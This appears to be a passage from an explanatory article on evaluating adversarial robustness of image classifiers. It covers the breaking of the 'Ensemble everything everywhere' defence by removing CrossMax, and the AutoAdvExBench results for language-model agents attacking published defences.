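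The robust ResNet-50 does well on the checks with available results. AutoAttack fooled it on 43.84% of images, far more than Square or any attack from a standard surrogate did, so gradient-based attacks seem to have worked better than random search. AutoAttack includes Square, however, so separate results for each component would be a stricter test. On the adversarially trained ImageNet model from the Robustness library, Square added almost nothing to targeted APGD.

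The other two checks require more than a single AutoAttack run at 4/255. The transfer attacks succeeded more often on the ResNet-50 each time the budget grew, as they should, but none came near 100%. A tester would need to run APGD with twice as many steps to see whether the 43.84% rises, and then increase the white-box budget until the attack succeeds on every image.

These checks can't prove that a model is robust or that it isn't. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass every check on their list, while some of the strongest defences fail at least one. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, for example, loses slightly more accuracy to the gradient-free Square attack than to any gradient-based attack in AutoAttack, but it still classifies most attacked digits correctly.

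### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

These problems also affect a more recent defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere", which Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed in 2024. It makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, without adversarial training.

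Two results gave reason to take the claim seriously. The defence had done well against AutoAttack. And when an attacker started from a blank image and pushed it towards "cat", with no limit on the size of the change, the result had catlike features, as it often does with robust models. This suggested that the gradients were useful.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its designers' code and attacked it with perturbations of up to 8/255. They found that much of its apparent robustness came from CrossMax, the rule that combines the layers' predictions. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers, and takes the third-highest value for each class. This masks the gradient, so they replaced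 CrossMax with a plain average, computed perturbations on that version, and applied them to the original defence.

The table gives accuracy (%) on 100 test images, with each row from "Transfer" to "More steps" adding to the attack above it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Transfer from the version without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
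| EOT | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More steps and draws, different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of two teams' attacks | 10.9 | 13.6 |

Transfer worked here because the surrogate was the target itself with one part changed. A separately trained network, even with the same architecture, would usually match the target much less closely.

Each figure comes from only 100 images and could be off by several points, but that can't account for a fall from 61.8% to 10.9%. Fort and Lakshminarayanan got their highest figures with larger models, longer training and added adversarial training, but they hadn't released those models, so the result doesn't cover them. A version with adversarial training might keep more accuracy, though thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone.

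### Can language models write the attacks?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested this claim in *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) by asking language-model agents to break published defences. Each agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and had to return perturbed images within the budget. It could write and run programs, check the results and try again.

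The benchmark has 51 implementations of defences taken from real research code, and 24 from a teaching course that rewrote defences to be easy to analyse. An agent succeeds if it reduces a model's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on unaltered images. In results from March 2025, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 11 of the 51 real implementations and 13 of the 24 teaching versions. With the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it broke 18 of the teaching versions but only six or nine of the real ones. (The paper gives both numbers.)

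Carlini and colleagues divided the work into four stages. The agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to classify images in the required form, made 22 of them differentiable, then got a working FGSM attack on 13 and a working PGD attack on 11. Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have.

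But the agent also failed to adapt its attacks to the defence. When a defence had obfuscated gradients that pointed the wrong way, the agent never found a correct fix. In one case, it replaced a non-differentiable operation with an invented gradient that returned the sum of the input pixels. This supplied the required gradient, but it was useless for an attack. Giving the agents a published attack on the same defence didn't significantly help.

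These scores probably understate what later models can do. Carlini and colleagues note that agents' success on SWE-bench, which tests fixing problems in real software, had risen from 4% to 55% in less than a year. A perfect score may still be impossible, because the benchmark includes a few forms of adversarial training. The half-accuracy rule is a rough measure of whether a defence has failed. The accuracy of the model from the Robustness library fell from 63.4% to 27.6% at 4/255, which would count as a successful attack even though the model is clearly more robust than a standard one.

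### How much depends on the attacker's skill?

If every defence needs its own attack, the measured accuracy depends on who designs the attack and how long they work on it. A defence that one researcher attacked for an afternoon may look better than one that a team of experts attacked for a month. This makes it hard to rank defences by their adaptive results. AutoAttack's fixed settings make ranking much fairer, but they don't work equally well against all defences. AutoAttack comes close to the best known attacks on ordinary adversarially trained models, but it overestimated the robust accuracy of the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence on CIFAR-10 by at least 50 percentage points.

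Finding an adversarial example may take an expert, but anyone with the model can check whether the example stays within the perturbation budget and changes the model's answer. Tramèr and colleagues offered their code or adversarial examples to the designers of all 13 defences. The designers of 12 acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the other didn't reply.

Attackers also make mistakes, so their results need checking too. In their first report on "Ensemble everything everywhere", some of the same researchers used perturbations up to ten times larger than the budget, because their attack ran in several stages and they measured each stage's changes from the previous stage's output instead of the original image. Fort, whose defence they were attacking, found the bug. For the corrected attack, the researchers saved the perturbed images and used a separate program to check them against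 the original images and the unmodified defence.

The corrected report combines the work of two teams, so it also gives some idea of how much the choice of attacker matters. One team built its attack on PGD and the other on APGD. Their best attacks left 11.3% and 13.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 13.8% and 15.9% on CIFAR-100. These differences are tiny compared with the difference between either team's attack and AutoAttack. The teams shared some techniques, including removing CrossMax, so their agreement isn't fully independent evidence.

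Testers can also check whether an attack is strong enough before relying on it. Zhang and colleagues used a test that replaces the model's final layer with one trained so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. A sound attack should find nearly all of these examples. The attack originally used to evaluate the defence found only 60%, which showed it was too weak without anyone designing a better one.
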